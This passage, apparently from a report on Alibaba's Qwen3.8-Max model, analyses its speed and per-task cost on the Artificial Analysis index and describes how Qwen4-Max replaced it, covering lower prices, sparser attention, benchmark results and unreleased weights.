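The model is also slow, averaging 43.3 minutes per index task compared with a median of 11.7. This is partly because it writes more, producing 151 million output tokens over the whole index against a median of 65.8 million. But it produces only 2.3 times as many tokens and takes 3.7 times as much time, so slower output probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

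Each task costs $10.03 on average, even though the model's output tokens are cheaper than the group's median of $10 per million. Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task from the number of output tokens and the output speed, here 66 tokens per second. Working backwards gives

43.3 × 60 × 66 ≈ 171,000 output tokens per task.

At $6 per million, these output tokens cost about $1.03, and input accounts for the other $9. Over the whole index, the model read about 97 tokens for every one it wrote, mostly because the harness resends the growing conversation at each step. A lower output price would therefore hardly reduce the bill, while fewer steps or cheaper caching would reduce it much more.

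The $10.03 isn't directly comparable with the August model's $1.14 because the tasks changed, but a customer with long, difficult jobs can expect a bill closer to $10.03.

### Replacement by Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, eleven weeks after the September update. Artificial Analysis now marks Qwen3.8-Max-0902 as deprecated and suggests the new model instead.

The clearest improvement is in cost. Artificial Analysis scored Qwen4-Max nine points higher than Qwen3.8-Max and ran the same tests for about 67% less, according to *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* ("First tests of Qwen4-Max: top-tier ability, costs slashed by 67%") (一水, 2026). If the comparison was with the September update on version 5, Qwen4-Max would score about 43 at roughly $3.30 per task, almost reaching the median that its predecessor missed by ten points.

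Alibaba's own test points the same way. On Work360, an in-house benchmark of office work, the cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62%, according to 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* ("Qwen launches a 2.4T flagship model with fewer tokens and lower API prices"). The model used between 24% and 35% fewer tokens. Even if the whole 35% reduction applied, the average price per token must have fallen to

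(1.67 ÷ 4.43) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 58%

of its earlier level. This is plausible because Alibaba cut the price of input by 25%, to $1.50 per million tokens, and of cached input by 70%. By this estimate, cheaper tokens contributed more to the saving than shorter work did.

A new design probably helped Alibaba lower its prices. Qwen4-Max still has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network, but uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion. In Qwen3.8-Max, one layer in four compared each token with all the earlier ones. Qwen4-Max first picks out the blocks of text that seem relevant, which saves computation on the long conversations that account for most of the cost of running an agent.

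Alibaba also reports progress on knowledge, where Qwen3.8-Max had hardly improved on its predecessor. Before any training for particular tasks, Qwen4-Max needed 13.2% fewer bits than Qwen3.8-Max to predict text in an in-house knowledge test. Fewer bits means better predictions, but doesn't show whether the finished model guesses less.

The new model came first in only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, by 박's count. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12. In coding, Alibaba placed its model ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

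Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). The company has promised to release smaller Qwen4 models but hasn't given their sizes or release dates. The August weights are still the only ones Alibaba has released from its Max line, so anyone who wants to run its largest open model must use a version without either later upgrade.
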